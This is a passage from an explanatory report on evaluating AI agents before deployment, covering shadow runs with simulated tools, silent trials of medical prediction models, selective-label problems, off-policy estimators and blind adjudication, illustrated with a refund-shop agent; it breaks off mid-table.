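These mismatches accumulate. If the agent and the clerks disagree on 5% of 1,000 daily requests, the imagined records gain about 50 differences a day. After 30 days there could be up to 1,500, and the agent would be deciding some requests based on payments that never happened. A long run would then measure how well the agent handles false records.

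For most shadow runs, it makes sense to keep the changes while a request is open, so that the agent can check its own refund, and discard them at each new request. The shop can also keep a ledger, which the agent doesn't see, of what the agent would have paid each customer. The ledger would show $330 for the kettle and toaster customer and flag her case. It can't show what the agent would have proposed if it had known about the earlier $60, but the shop can find out by running the toaster request again with a total of $260.

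### Letting another model write the reply

For services the shop can't fork, a second language model can read the agent's call and write the reply the real service would probably give. It can handle calls that nobody prepared a stub for and vary its replies, but keeping track of what has changed is harder.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the results of tool calls, using 400 calls from 167 software environments. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tool's code and the exact state before each call. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and the resulting state, and the researchers compared these predictions with what happened when they ran the code. When a call changed nothing, the models got the resulting state right at least 97% of the time. When it changed something, they got it right only 10% to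 23% of the time. On calls that made exactly five changes, no model got more than 4% right.

The scoring was strict because a single wrong field counted as a failure, and some fields, such as the time at which a call ran, were impossible to predict. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and newer ones may do better. But a correct reply can accompany a wrong state, which matters for a shadow run however strict the scoring. For four of the models, on calls with three or more changes, between 50% and 64% of the wrong states came with a reply that matched the real one exactly. In the kettle case, the simulator could return a perfect confirmation of the refund and then get the history wrong one step later, and a person reading the log would see no sign of the problem in the confirmation.

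Keeping the state outside the simulator should help. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulator that tracks the task's state and uses it to keep replies consistent. The paper also tests whether another model can still judge from the log if an agent succeeded. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and it recognised 87.5% of failures with both. A shop using simulated tools would therefore wrongly mark a few more good runs as failures.

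The simulator also needs the right starting information. *MCP-Persona* (2026) notes that a simulator can fail because it lacks a record that exists in the real system, such as a user ID. To compare simulated tools with real ones, the researchers rebuilt the state before each real call and gave it to the simulator.

Another approach is to invent as little as possible. In *Firefly* (2026), a program searches a store of real replies, and a model decides whether any of them fits the agent's call. Of the replies that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. When no stored reply fits, the agent gets an error message. The error keeps made-up facts out of the log, but the real service might have answered normally, so the shop should mark these cases and examine them separately.

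### OpenAI's test of simulated tools

OpenAI has combined several of these methods. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes estimating a new model's behavior by giving it conversations that people had with an older one. This is replay rather than shadow mode, but it has the same problem with tools. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that rebuilding the exact state of outside systems can be infeasible, while letting an unreleased model act on live ones could cause the harm they want to predict.

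The researchers used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's coding agent, Codex, running on GPT-5.4. They kept each session up to the final turn and had GPT-5.5 redo that turn, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. They gave the simulator four aids, each of which has a rough counterpart in the refund shop.

| Aid | How the simulator could use it | Counterpart in the shop |
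|---|---|---|
| The original session | Repeat the recorded result for an identical call, or adapt it for a similar one | The provider's reply to the clerk, if she has already paid |
| The code as it stood at the time | Run commands that needed no network and return the actual results | A fork of the shop's database |
| Past calls and replies from other sessions | See what a tool's replies normally look like | Stored replies from the payment provider |
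| Read-only network access | Find out what a network call would probably have returned | Live lookups through the gateway |

To measure realism, the researchers showed a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, the real and simulated final turns in random order and asked which was real. It chose the simulated turn 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the turns apart. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the gains seemed to add up.

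The aids account for much of this result, and two of them let the simulator obtain real results instead of predicting them. A shop that gave a model only a description of its payment provider shouldn't expect a result close to 49.5%.

The score also depends on how good the discriminator is. The researchers spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator's and the discriminator's prompts, which makes the test harder than a single attempt would. But both used the same model and could share blind spots, so a stronger discriminator might still find differences.

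More importantly, a simulated reply can look real but be wrong. If the true refund total is $260 and the simulator returns $250, a discriminator without the customer's history has no basis for flagging the error, but the agent might then propose a refund that breaks the cap. The 49.5% is also an average over many ordinary sessions, so it could hide bad simulation in the rare situations where a model misbehaves, and a forecast of how often a model misbehaves depends on those situations. In the paper's separate forecasts for ChatGPT, most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one.

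As a more direct check, OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions and compared the rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. OpenAI says they agreed "just about, within error bars". This is better evidence than the discriminator's score because it tests the quantity that the forecast is meant to predict. But it is also the easiest case for the simulator, because a model redoing its own work will often make the same calls, and the original session already contains the replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these recorded replies are less useful when a new model takes a very different path.

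When a clerk and the agent choose the same refund, a shop in shadow mode can check its simulator by comparing the simulated reply with the provider's real reply to the clerk. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) contains a scoring guide for this kind of comparison, with criteria for whether the facts in the simulated reply match the real one and whether the reply is consistent with what the tool returned earlier. The shop should also compare the refund histories afterwards, which could reveal that a convincing simulated confirmation was wrong. These checks cover only the cases where the agent and the clerk agree, because otherwise there is no real reply to the agent's action.

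## Correctness when the true answer arrives whatever is done

The candidate's logged proposals are easiest to check when it states a fact or makes a prediction that later events will prove right or wrong even if nobody acts on it. For example, the refund agent might log on Monday that a missing parcel won't arrive by Friday. Nobody at the shop sees the prediction, and on Friday evening the courier's delivery record shows whether it was correct.

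Hospitals have published the most about this kind of test. Their models predict, for example, that a kidney is obstructed or that a patient will develop an infection, and doctors usually find out within days or months whether the prediction was right.

### Matching predictions to outcomes

The team needs to log when the candidate made each prediction, when the event happened and when staff learned of it. If a laboratory confirmed an infection at 2 p.m. and the candidate predicted it at 3 p.m., the laboratory result may have been among the candidate's inputs. The team also has to store each prediction before the outcome is known, together with the candidate's version, in a form nobody can edit afterwards.

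Matching predictions to outcomes is simple when each case has one of each. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that researchers ran on 1,052 admissions to the children's heart services at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London between January and June 2024. When each child was admitted, the model predicted how long they would stay, and the hospital stored the prediction where clinicians couldn't see it. The researchers then compared the prediction with the actual length of stay.

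A model that makes a new prediction every hour also needs a rule for matching predictions to outcomes. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, tested hourly warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They silenced the system for six hours after each alarm, and counted an alarm as correct if sepsis began within the next 48 hours, so an alarm 49 hours before sepsis was a mistake. A cutoff is reasonable, but a team that sets it after seeing the outcomes can pick whichever window makes its model look best.

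### The kidney trial

Between August and December 2020, a team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children tested a model that read ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney due to poor drainage. Some cases clear up without treatment and others need surgery. The team hoped the model could tell them apart early and spare children some invasive tests. *The silent trial* reports that doctors treated the children as usual while separate researchers recorded the model's predictions and later checked which children had surgery.

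The main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The model's AUC was 0.90 on a randomly chosen fifth of the original data, but 0.50 on the 523 scans from the silent trial. In the trial, it labelled every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that weren't. The confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the model was giving practically every image the same score.

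The team found three differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% against 36%). The original images were JPEG files, whereas the new ones were PNG files. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Also converting the new images to JPEG raised it to 0.85, and converting them without adding age and side raised it to 0.84. The paper's summary attributes the improvement to correcting all three problems, but on these figures the file format accounted for nearly all of the drop in AUC.

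The team had found the fault by studying those 523 scans, so it needed new patients to test the fix. It retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans, where the AUC was 0.91. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 97% of the 75 obstructed kidneys and cleared 54% of the 636 others. This meant about 73 correct warnings and 293 false ones, so four out of five warnings were wrong despite the high AUC.

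The researchers also checked for bias between groups of patients and reported that the model caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group, but the 100% result for girls comes from only six obstructed scans. They also wrote that the model cleared more than half of the healthy kidneys in every group, although their table gives 48% for children with swelling on the left side.

### Separating faults in the data from changes in the patients

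The kidney study is now mainly of historical interest, as an early example of a silent trial catching a failure that did not show up in recorded data. A much larger trial at the University of Michigan, from July 2020 to June 2021, provides a way to measure where such a failure comes from. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that estimated each patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection, in hospital. Only the researchers could see the scores. Of 26,864 hospital stays, 188 led to a positive test.

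The model had done slightly better on recorded data from the previous year. Part of the difference could come from changes in patients and care, and part from the live data feed. To separate the two, the researchers extracted the records for the same period again after the trial, this time from the hospital's research database, and ran the model on them.

```
AUC, previous year, research database      0.778
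AUC, trial year, research database         0.783
AUC, trial year, live data                 0.767

Loss from changes over time    0.778 - 0.783 = -0.005
Loss from the live data feed   0.783 - 0.767 =  0.016
Total loss                     0.778 - 0.767 =  0.011
```

On this measure, the model would have done slightly better in the trial year if it had received the same tidy data as before. The differences are small, though, and the confidence interval for the total loss includes zero. By contrast, the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 because of changes over time and only from 0.186 to 0.189 because of the live feed. The paper's summary attributes most of the gap to the feed, but that is true only for the model's ranking of patients, not for the accuracy of its probabilities.

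The comparison is more useful for finding specific faults. Of the model's 8,070 input features, 77% differed at least once between the live feed and the database, and 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. When the researchers replaced the live medication histories with the database versions, the AUC for the first half of the trial rose from 0.769 to 0.787. Most of these faults don't appear in a replay because the stored record has since been completed and corrected.

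| Fault | What can happen in live running | What the stored record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Late data | Results take hours to reach the model | Every result is there |
| Backdated entries | A nurse types in an 8 a.m. temperature at noon, too late for a 9 a.m. prediction | A temperature at 8 a.m. |
| Revised values | An address, weight or admission status changes during the stay | Often only the final value |
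| Outages | The Michigan model produced no scores on 10 of 356 days | The missing days, filled in later |
| Changed formats | The Toronto model received PNG files | JPEG files like those used in training |
| Unfinished text | A doctor has written half a note | The completed note |

Outages caused the largest errors in individual cases. In 46 hospital stays, the live and database scores differed by more than half the full scale, and 41 of those stays included many days when the live feed had failed. Errors in so few stays barely change an average over 26,864, so a team also needs to look at the worst cases one by one.

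Ötles and colleagues could do all this because they kept the live inputs as well as the scores. A shop could do the same with its parcel predictions by saving the tracking data the agent received and comparing it with the courier's records a week later. If the courier often uploads Monday's scans on Tuesday, a replay from the later records will include scans the agent didn't have when it made its predictions.

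### A language model in two emergency departments

The San Diego sepsis trial included a language model in this kind of test. An older model called COMPOSER estimated each patient's risk from measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. If the risk was above 0.75, the system raised an alarm immediately. If it was between 0.5 and 0.75, Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, searched the patient's notes for signs of illness, and a separate calculation used those signs to rank 19 possible conditions. The system then raised an alarm only if severe sepsis was in the top five and the notes suggested a bacterial infection.

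The system ran silently in two emergency departments from 1 May to 15 June 2024. The analysis covered 754 visits, 139 of them with sepsis.

| | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, recorded visits from 2023 | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| Full system, live in 2024 | 70.8% | 58.2% |
| COMPOSER alone, live in 2024 | 70.8% | 25.1% |

Unlike the kidney model, this one did about as well live as it had on recorded data, even though some of the notes were unfinished. This may be because the team extracted the recorded and live data through the same standard interfaces. Mixtral is far weaker than current language models, so the trial is poor evidence of what a newer one could do. But it does show that adding a language model to an existing predictor can remove false alarms in live use without missing more cases.

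The absolute figures deserve more caution than the comparison. Shashikumar and colleagues included only visits in which COMPOSER's risk score went above 0.5 at least once, so a septic patient whose score stayed low doesn't count as a missed case. They also counted an alarm as false only if severe sepsis was first in the ranking, although a place in the top five was enough to raise an alarm. Nurses could therefore have received more false alarms than the 58.2% implies.

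A team should report how early the correct alarms came as well as how many there were. An alarm two minutes before the onset of sepsis counts as correct under the 48-hour rule but gives a nurse almost no time to act. Predictions began two hours after a patient arrived, and half of the septic patients met the definition of sepsis within 2.3 hours. For them, a note that was 20 minutes late could leave no warning time, because the language model had nothing to read until a doctor had started one.

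### What silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, the Adelaide-led review published in *Nature Health* in February 2026, found that the 75 trials it covered mostly reported technical measures such as the AUC and the share of alarms that were correct. Far fewer trials checked the model's output against what was clinically true for the patients, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The review also found little discussion of how staff would use the tools or what patients and other affected people thought of them. The kidney team was unusual in asking families, though only 44 replied. About two thirds of those supported the use of AI in their child's care.

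An AUC requires some record of the right answer, but that record can be a billing code or a database entry that no clinician has checked. Lana Tikhomirov, who co-wrote the review, told Adelaide University that some trials used measures with no clinical use and others reported the bare minimum. Her co-author Melissa McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, which is writing guidance for silent trials. McCradden traces the project to her work at the Toronto children's hospital in 2019, according to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025).

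Other researchers have found even less evidence. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) looked for studies of how medical AI performs after development and included only 18. Some were silent trials, which they treat as a bridge between development and full use. They call the evidence from this phase "conceptually unsettled". Terms are also used loosely. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* describes its comparison of 493 past admissions as a "retrospective shadow-mode" evaluation. In this report's terms that is a replay, and it would miss most of the faults in the Michigan data.

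### When treatment makes a correct warning look false

Hiding the candidate's prediction keeps it from changing the outcome, but other people still can. If the candidate predicts that a parcel will be late, and a clerk notices that it hasn't moved and phones the courier, the parcel may arrive on time. The prediction will then count as wrong, even though the parcel would have been late without the call.

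Hospital staff try to prevent the events that models predict. Suppose 100 patients will develop sepsis unless treated, and a silent model flags 80 of them. It also raises 60 alarms for patients who were never in danger. Nurses independently spot and treat some of the 80, preventing sepsis in 20.

| | If nobody had intervened | In the trial's records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 80 |
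| Correct alarms | 80 | 60 |
| False alarms | 60 | 80 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 80% | 75% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 57% | 43% |

The model looks worse when the staff are better at their jobs. A hospital that compared two models at different sites could therefore prefer the one tested where the nurses were slower.

The San Diego team looked for signs of this by reviewing 50 patients whose alarms had counted as false. Two doctors read the records and agreed that 31 of the 50 had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm went off. The paper argues that such patients could have benefited from an alarm, since antibiotics might prevent sepsis. That is plausible, but both reviewers co-wrote the study, and a suspected infection isn't proof that sepsis would have followed. The method is still good because it judges an alarm by the patient's condition at the time, not by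 what happened after two days of treatment. *AI as an intervention* recommends a related approach for silent trials, which is to measure an earlier outcome that correlates with the one that matters.

The definition of the outcome can also depend on what doctors do. In San Diego, a patient counted as having an infection only if doctors took a blood culture and gave intravenous antibiotics for at least four days. When doctors had already ordered both a culture and antibiotics, 81.3% of the system's alarms were correct, compared with 58.2% overall. Part of that difference may arise because those patients had already met part of the definition. In Michigan, doctors tested for *C. difficile* only when they suspected it, so if the model caught an infection that nobody suspected, it counted as a false alarm. In Toronto, the true answer was whether the child had surgery, which the researchers acknowledge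 can depend on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

None of these outcomes is as independent as a courier's scan. Trial teams can reduce the problem by recording treatments given between the prediction and the outcome, and reporting treated patients separately. Leaving those patients out would make the sample misleading, because staff tend to treat the sickest and most obvious cases. The problem is worse when the outcome depends on the action the candidate proposes, as it does for most of an agent's decisions.

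### A danger that only the silent system has detected

A sepsis system running silently may give a very high score to a patient when no doctor or nurse has noticed anything wrong. If the score stays hidden, the patient could die even though the hospital's software had detected the danger. If staff act on it, they are treating the patient on the basis of an unproven prediction, and researchers can no longer learn what would have happened otherwise.

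Researchers usually defend keeping predictions silent on the grounds that nobody yet knows whether they are any good. *The silent trial* argues that researchers have an ethical duty to test a model where its mistakes can't harm patients, and the kidney results support this. If doctors had followed the first version, they would have treated every child as having an obstruction. But the paper doesn't give a rule for when researchers should reveal the predictions.

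This defence weakens as evidence of accuracy builds up. At the threshold used in Michigan, only 2.6% of the patients flagged had a positive test, so acting on the scores would have meant warning about 38 patients for each infection found. In San Diego, more than half of the alarms counted as correct. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, a paper on AI and suicide prevention, suggests that a reliable prediction may make a risk "foreseeable", which strengthens the case for acting on it. The paper is about systems in use, but the same reasoning would make it hard to justify continuing a silent trial for months after the model had been shown to be accurate.

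It is also uncertain whether speaking up would help. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 visits to Kenyan clinics where clinicians did see a language model's advice. The review found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, and more than half of them ended up in the final notes. In 8.0% of visits, the advice fully removed a risk in the clinician's original notes. A later randomised trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found no safety problem but also no significant reduction in treatment failures. Both studies tested general advice on ordinary visits, so they are weak evidence about a rare alarm for a dying patient. There is some evidence that alerts help with sepsis. Shashikumar and colleagues report that in-hospital sepsis deaths fell by 17% in relative terms when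 COMPOSER's alerts went live in two San Diego emergency departments, though this was an association, not a randomised trial result.

Some designs avoid part of the dilemma. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a Singapore test of a chatbot for patients awaiting surgery, in which five nurses and five junior doctors made their own decisions before consulting the chatbot. This keeps the human decision independent, and a nurse who learns of a danger she missed may still have time to respond. The design suits planned surgery better than an urgent sepsis alarm.

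Ethical oversight of these trials varies. The Singapore hospital decided that its test needed no ethics approval because it was a quality assessment. A review board approved the San Diego trial and waived the requirement for patients' consent. *From bedside to bench*, published in June 2026, says that no ethical guidance exists specifically for research on predictive AI in medicine, so for now each team has to set its own rules.

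A sensible rule would establish, before the first patient enrolls, who can see the scores and when. If researchers read the log only once a month, nobody will knowingly withhold a warning that could still save someone, although some people will see this as a convenient way to avoid deciding whether to act. For a fast and deadly condition, the hospital could instead send only the highest scores to a doctor outside the treating team, who would examine the patient's record and call the ward if she agreed. The kidney trial had less need of this, because doctors follow such children with scans over several years. Each call to the ward would leave the trial with one fewer outcome unaffected by the scores, and the team should report those patients separately, since a warning that led to treatment may look like a false alarm in the records.

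## Correctness when the outcome depends on the action taken

A courier's scan shows whether a parcel was late no matter what the agent predicted, but most of the refund agent's decisions can't be checked this way. If a clerk declines a request that the agent would have paid, the shop never learns whether the customer was honest. The shop always has the clerk's decision, though, so the easiest way to measure the agent is to count how often it agrees with the clerk.

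### What an agreement rate measures

Suppose a ten-day shadow run covers 10,000 requests, and the only options are to approve or decline. Staff approve 8,000 and decline 2,000. The agent makes the same decision as staff in 9,400 cases, an agreement rate of 94%.

An agent that approved every request without reading it would agree with staff 80% of the time, because staff approve 80% of requests. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce. In this run the agent approves 78% of requests. If staff and agent each approved requests at random at these rates, they would both approve 62.4% of requests and both decline 4.4%, so they would agree on 66.8%.

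```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
      = (0.940 - 0.668) / (1 - 0.668)
      = 0.82
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the agent still matches the staff closely. But the staff can be wrong. If fraudsters have learned which stories the clerks believe, an agent that correctly rejects those stories will have a lower kappa than one that accepts them.

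ezrules' *Shipping Rule Changes with Less Guesswork* is frank about this. Its comparison page shows how far a new rule's decisions differ from current ones, and the operator has to judge whether the difference is acceptable. ezrules also resets the counts when a user deploys a new version of the rule. The refund shop should do the same if it changes the agent's prompt on day six, because a rate pooled over all ten days would describe neither version.

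An average can also hide poor results on one type of task. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software that chooses how an AI agent should handle each task, warns that a policy may help with research tasks and harm document work while its overall average looks fine. The shop's 94% agreement could consist of 99% on 9,000 requests about lost parcels and 49% on 1,000 about damaged goods.

### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

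Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded right answer for a case, and labels are selective when someone's decision determines which cases get one. In their bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge releases them. Because the judge chooses whom to release, the released defendants aren't a random sample, and a model that predicts well for them may do badly for those the judge detained.

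The Michigan infection trial had a mild form of the problem, since doctors tested only patients they suspected of having the infection. *AI as an intervention* describes a more severe form. Doctors diagnose structural heart disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much as an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. AI models can look for the disease in the ECG, but researchers can check the results only for patients whose doctor also ordered the scan. The patients whom doctors have missed, and whom the model could help most, have no scan result to check against. The disease is also not equally common in scanned and unscanned patients, so the share of the model's alarms that are correct among scanned patients may not hold for everyone with an ECG.

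The missing labels fall on one side. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company as a graduate student. When the model was stricter than the loan officers, the company had repayment records and could see who was right. When the model would have lent and the officers refused, there was no loan and no record. The refund shop is in the same position:

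| Staff | Agent | Requests | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 7,600 | 152 |
| Approve | Decline | 400 | 100 |
| Decline | Approve | 200 | Unknown |
| Decline | Decline | 1,800 | Unknown |

The shop has investigated every refund it paid, so it knows the first two numbers. It can calculate the staff's fraud rate exactly, but the agent's rate depends on the 200 requests that only the agent would have paid.

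```
Staff                                    (152 + 100) / 8,000 = 3.15%
Agent, if none of the 200 is fraudulent          152 / 7,800 = 1.95%
Agent, if all 200 are fraudulent         (152 + 200) / 7,800 = 4.51%
```

The agent's fraud rate is lower than the staff's if 93 or fewer of the 200 are fraudulent, and higher otherwise. So an agent that agrees with the staff 94% of the time could be much better or much worse than they are at avoiding fraud.

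The fraud rate also leaves out honest customers who are refused their money. Of the 400 requests that only the agent declined, 300 were honest. Suppose f of the 200 unknown requests are fraudulent. Where the staff and the agent differed, the staff made 100 wrong payments and 200 − f wrong refusals, a total of 300 − f mistakes. The agent would have made f wrong payments and 300 wrong refusals, a total of 300 + f. If the shop considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, the agent can't do better than the staff whatever f is, even though its fraud rate might be far lower.

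Most shops consider one error, paying a fraudster or refusing an honest customer, worse than the other, and they should decide how much worse before looking at the results. If refusing an honest customer is only a tenth as bad as paying a fraudster, the agent does better when f is 81 or less. The 1,800 requests that both declined don't affect the comparison, since any mistakes there are common to both. Some of those requests may still have come from honest customers, and neither the agreement rate nor the fraud rate indicates how many.

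### Estimating the candidate's results from the incumbent's decisions

Off-policy evaluation methods estimate how well one decision policy would have performed, using data collected under another. *AI as an intervention* recommends them alongside silent trials and says medical researchers use them too rarely, but warns that their assumptions may not hold in practice.

The basic version is the inverse-propensity estimator. A propensity is the probability that the incumbent takes a given action in a given case.

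```
estimate = (1/n) × sum over all cases i of  [ π(a_i | x_i) / μ(a_i | x_i) ] × r_i
```

| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of cases | 10,000 |
| x_i | What was on record about case i | The order, the complaint, the refund history |
| a_i | The action the incumbent took | Approve or decline |
| r_i | The result of that action | 1 if the shop paid a fraudster, otherwise 0 |
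| μ(a_i \| x_i) | The probability that the incumbent takes that action in such a case | How often staff approve or decline requests like this one |
| π(a_i \| x_i) | The probability that the candidate takes it | 1 if the agent would do the same, otherwise 0 |

For an agent that always gives the same answer to the same request, π is 1 or 0. The estimator therefore uses only the cases in which staff did what the agent would have done, and it gives more weight to those in which staff were less likely to do so. If the agent would approve every request of some kind and staff approve a random quarter of them, each approved request gets a weight of 4, so it represents itself and three that staff declined.

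The estimator requires overlap, meaning that staff must have some chance of taking any action the agent would take. Suppose the clerks follow fixed habits, so that every μ for the action they took is 1, and they would always decline the 200 disputed requests. The formula doesn't divide by zero, which would at least alert the analyst, because the sum contains only actions that staff took. Each of the 200 enters as "decline", which the agent would not have chosen, so π is 0 and the request adds nothing. The total is the 152 frauds that both approved, or 1.95% of the agent's 7,800 approvals. This is the agent's true fraud rate only if all 200 customers were honest, so it is the lowest rate possible. Before calculating anything, an analyst should therefore list the cases in which staff had little or no chance of taking the agent's action.

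Clerks also don't record probabilities, so the shop has to estimate μ from how often they approve similar requests. But requests that look similar in the database may not have looked similar to the clerk. D'Amour calls the unrecorded inputs to a clerk's decision "intangibles". For example, clerks might receive 100 requests without a photo, phone each customer, and pay the 50 who sound convincing. If 2 of those 50 requests prove fraudulent, the estimator doubles this to 4 for all 100, because half were approved. If 20 of the 50 refused requests were also fraudulent, the true number is 22.

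### Ways to fill the gap, and what they cost

The surest remedy is to observe some of the missing outcomes by paying a random sample of the requests that the agent would approve but the clerk has declined. If the shop's software selected one in ten, the shop would pay about 20 of the 200. If 6 of these prove fraudulent, the best estimate for all 200 is 60, which would give the agent a fraud rate of 2.72%, lower than the staff's.

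Twenty payments are too few to be confident, though. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 20 runs from about 15% to 52%, or 29 to 104 frauds among the 200, which includes the break-even point of 94. With 50 payments and 15 frauds, the interval runs from about 19% to 44%, or 38 to 88 frauds, all below break-even, so the agent is probably ahead. The shop would pay 15 refunds to fraudsters, and it would be in the awkward position of deciding by lottery which customers get their money. In effect, this is a small canary release aimed at the cases with missing outcomes. The shop could limit the test to refunds under $50, but then it would learn nothing about larger ones. A judge or surgeon could rarely justify deciding cases by lottery.

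A cheaper method is to predict the missing outcomes. The shop can train a model on the 8,000 refunds it paid and use it to estimate how many of the 200 were fraudulent. This assumes that a request staff declined is like an approved one with the same details on file, which the phone calls contradict. Statisticians can combine prediction with weighting:

```
estimate = average over all cases of
           predicted result of the candidate's action
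           + weight × (actual result - predicted result)
```

The weight is 1/μ when the incumbent took the candidate's action and 0 when it didn't. The estimator is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer in large samples if either the predictions or the propensities are right. For the 200 requests the weight is always 0, so the correction is 0 and the estimate uses only the prediction.

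*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests that when experts all make the same decision on a certain kind of case, a model can learn from that decision as though it were an outcome. This works if the experts agree because they know something, but the clerks might instead share a bad habit, such as declining every request without a photo because a former manager told them to.

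The shop can also use differences in leniency between clerks, a method Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction. Suppose the shop assigns requests to clerks at random, and out of 1,000 requests each, a lenient clerk approves 900 and a strict one 800. The agent ranks the lenient clerk's 900 approvals by risk and removes the riskiest 100. The shop paid all 900, so it knows how many of the remaining 800 were fraudulent and can compare that with the number among the strict clerk's 800 approvals. It doesn't need to know what the clerks saw or heard. But the method can't test an agent that would approve more requests than the most lenient clerk. It also can't show how the agent would do on requests that clerk declined, and the agent's value may lie in approving some of those.

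The last option is to assume nothing and report the range, as with 1.95% to 4.51%. If the researcher compares total mistakes and counts a wrong refusal as ℓ times as bad as a wrong payment, D'Amour gives the range's width as (1 + ℓ) times the share of cases that the incumbent declined and the candidate would have approved. For the shop, with ℓ = 1, this is 2 × 2%, or 400 mistakes in 10,000 requests, which matches the calculation above. The range requires nothing extra and can't mislead, but it will be too wide to use if the candidate often approves requests that staff decline.

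### A bail algorithm that never decided a case

Ranges can still be enough to answer a question. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge either released the person on a signed promise to return or required cash bail, a deposit the person had to pay to get out. An algorithm recommended one or the other but never decided a case, and the researchers chose at random whether the judge saw its recommendation.

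In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the algorithm's recommendation, the judge and the algorithm disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge required none, so court records could show whether the person then missed a hearing or committed a crime. The outcome was missing only in the other 89. A candidate that is mostly stricter than the current decision-maker, as this algorithm was, is easier to evaluate.

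The researchers found that the algorithm alone would have required cash bail from substantially more people who would have caused no trouble. For new violent crime, the judge was preferable if a needless cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a violent crime by someone released without it. For missed hearings, the threshold was 1.63. Below these values, the data didn't show which was better, and they didn't show the algorithm to be preferable at any value from 0.01 to 100. The researchers also looked for a rule on when the judge should follow the algorithm, counting every unknown outcome against it. The best rule they found reduced the worst-case error rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

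They then gave the same cases to Llama 3, an open language model that was not part of the experiment. It too would have imposed far more needless cash bail than the judge did. Llama 3 is well behind current models, and it received only 12 recorded characteristics of each person, so the result is weak evidence about what a newer model would do. The study also used interim data from about 40% of the enrolled cases. It is useful here for its method, which the refund shop could apply to any agent that produces a decision for each logged request.

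Showing the recommendation in a random half of cases also narrowed the ranges. A judge who sees the recommendation may release some people they would otherwise have held, or hold some they would otherwise have released, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could learn from outcomes in both halves. If the shop copied this design, clerks would see the agent's proposals in half the cases, and only the other half would still be a shadow run.

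### Adjudication

For many disagreements, the shop can ask an experienced person to review the case and decide which decision was right. This doesn't reveal the missing outcome, but an expert with an hour and the full file may spot a forged photo that a clerk with two minutes missed.

Reviewing only the disagreements would miss 60% of the known bad payments, because the agent agreed with staff on 152 of the 252 fraudulent refunds they paid. Teams naturally begin with the disagreements because there are only 600 of them and each contains at least one decision to explain. The shop could review all 600, plus a random 470 of the 9,400 agreements, which is one in twenty. If reviewers find 9 wrong decisions among the 470, the shop can estimate about 180 in all 9,400. This is inverse-propensity weighting again, and it works well here because the shop chose the sampling probability itself and every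 case had some chance of being reviewed.

Reviewers shouldn't know which decision came from the agent, because some will distrust software and others will side with it against a colleague they consider careless. The shop should show the two decisions in random order and in the same format. It should also remove or rewrite the written reasons, because an agent's full paragraphs are easy to tell from a clerk's short notes, such as "no photo, declined". Reviewers should start from the information that was available at the time, because the warning signs will look obvious if they already know that a refund went to a fraudster. Two people should judge each case separately, and a third should decide if they disagree. If two experienced reviewers agree on only 90% of the disputed cases, the shop can't demand that the agent match one of them on 95%.

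If each case takes ten minutes, two reviewers would each need about 180 hours to review all 1,070 cases, so most teams would use a smaller sample.

Once the reviewers have given their verdict, someone can reveal the sources, check the log and sort each mismatch by its cause.

| Cause | Example | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
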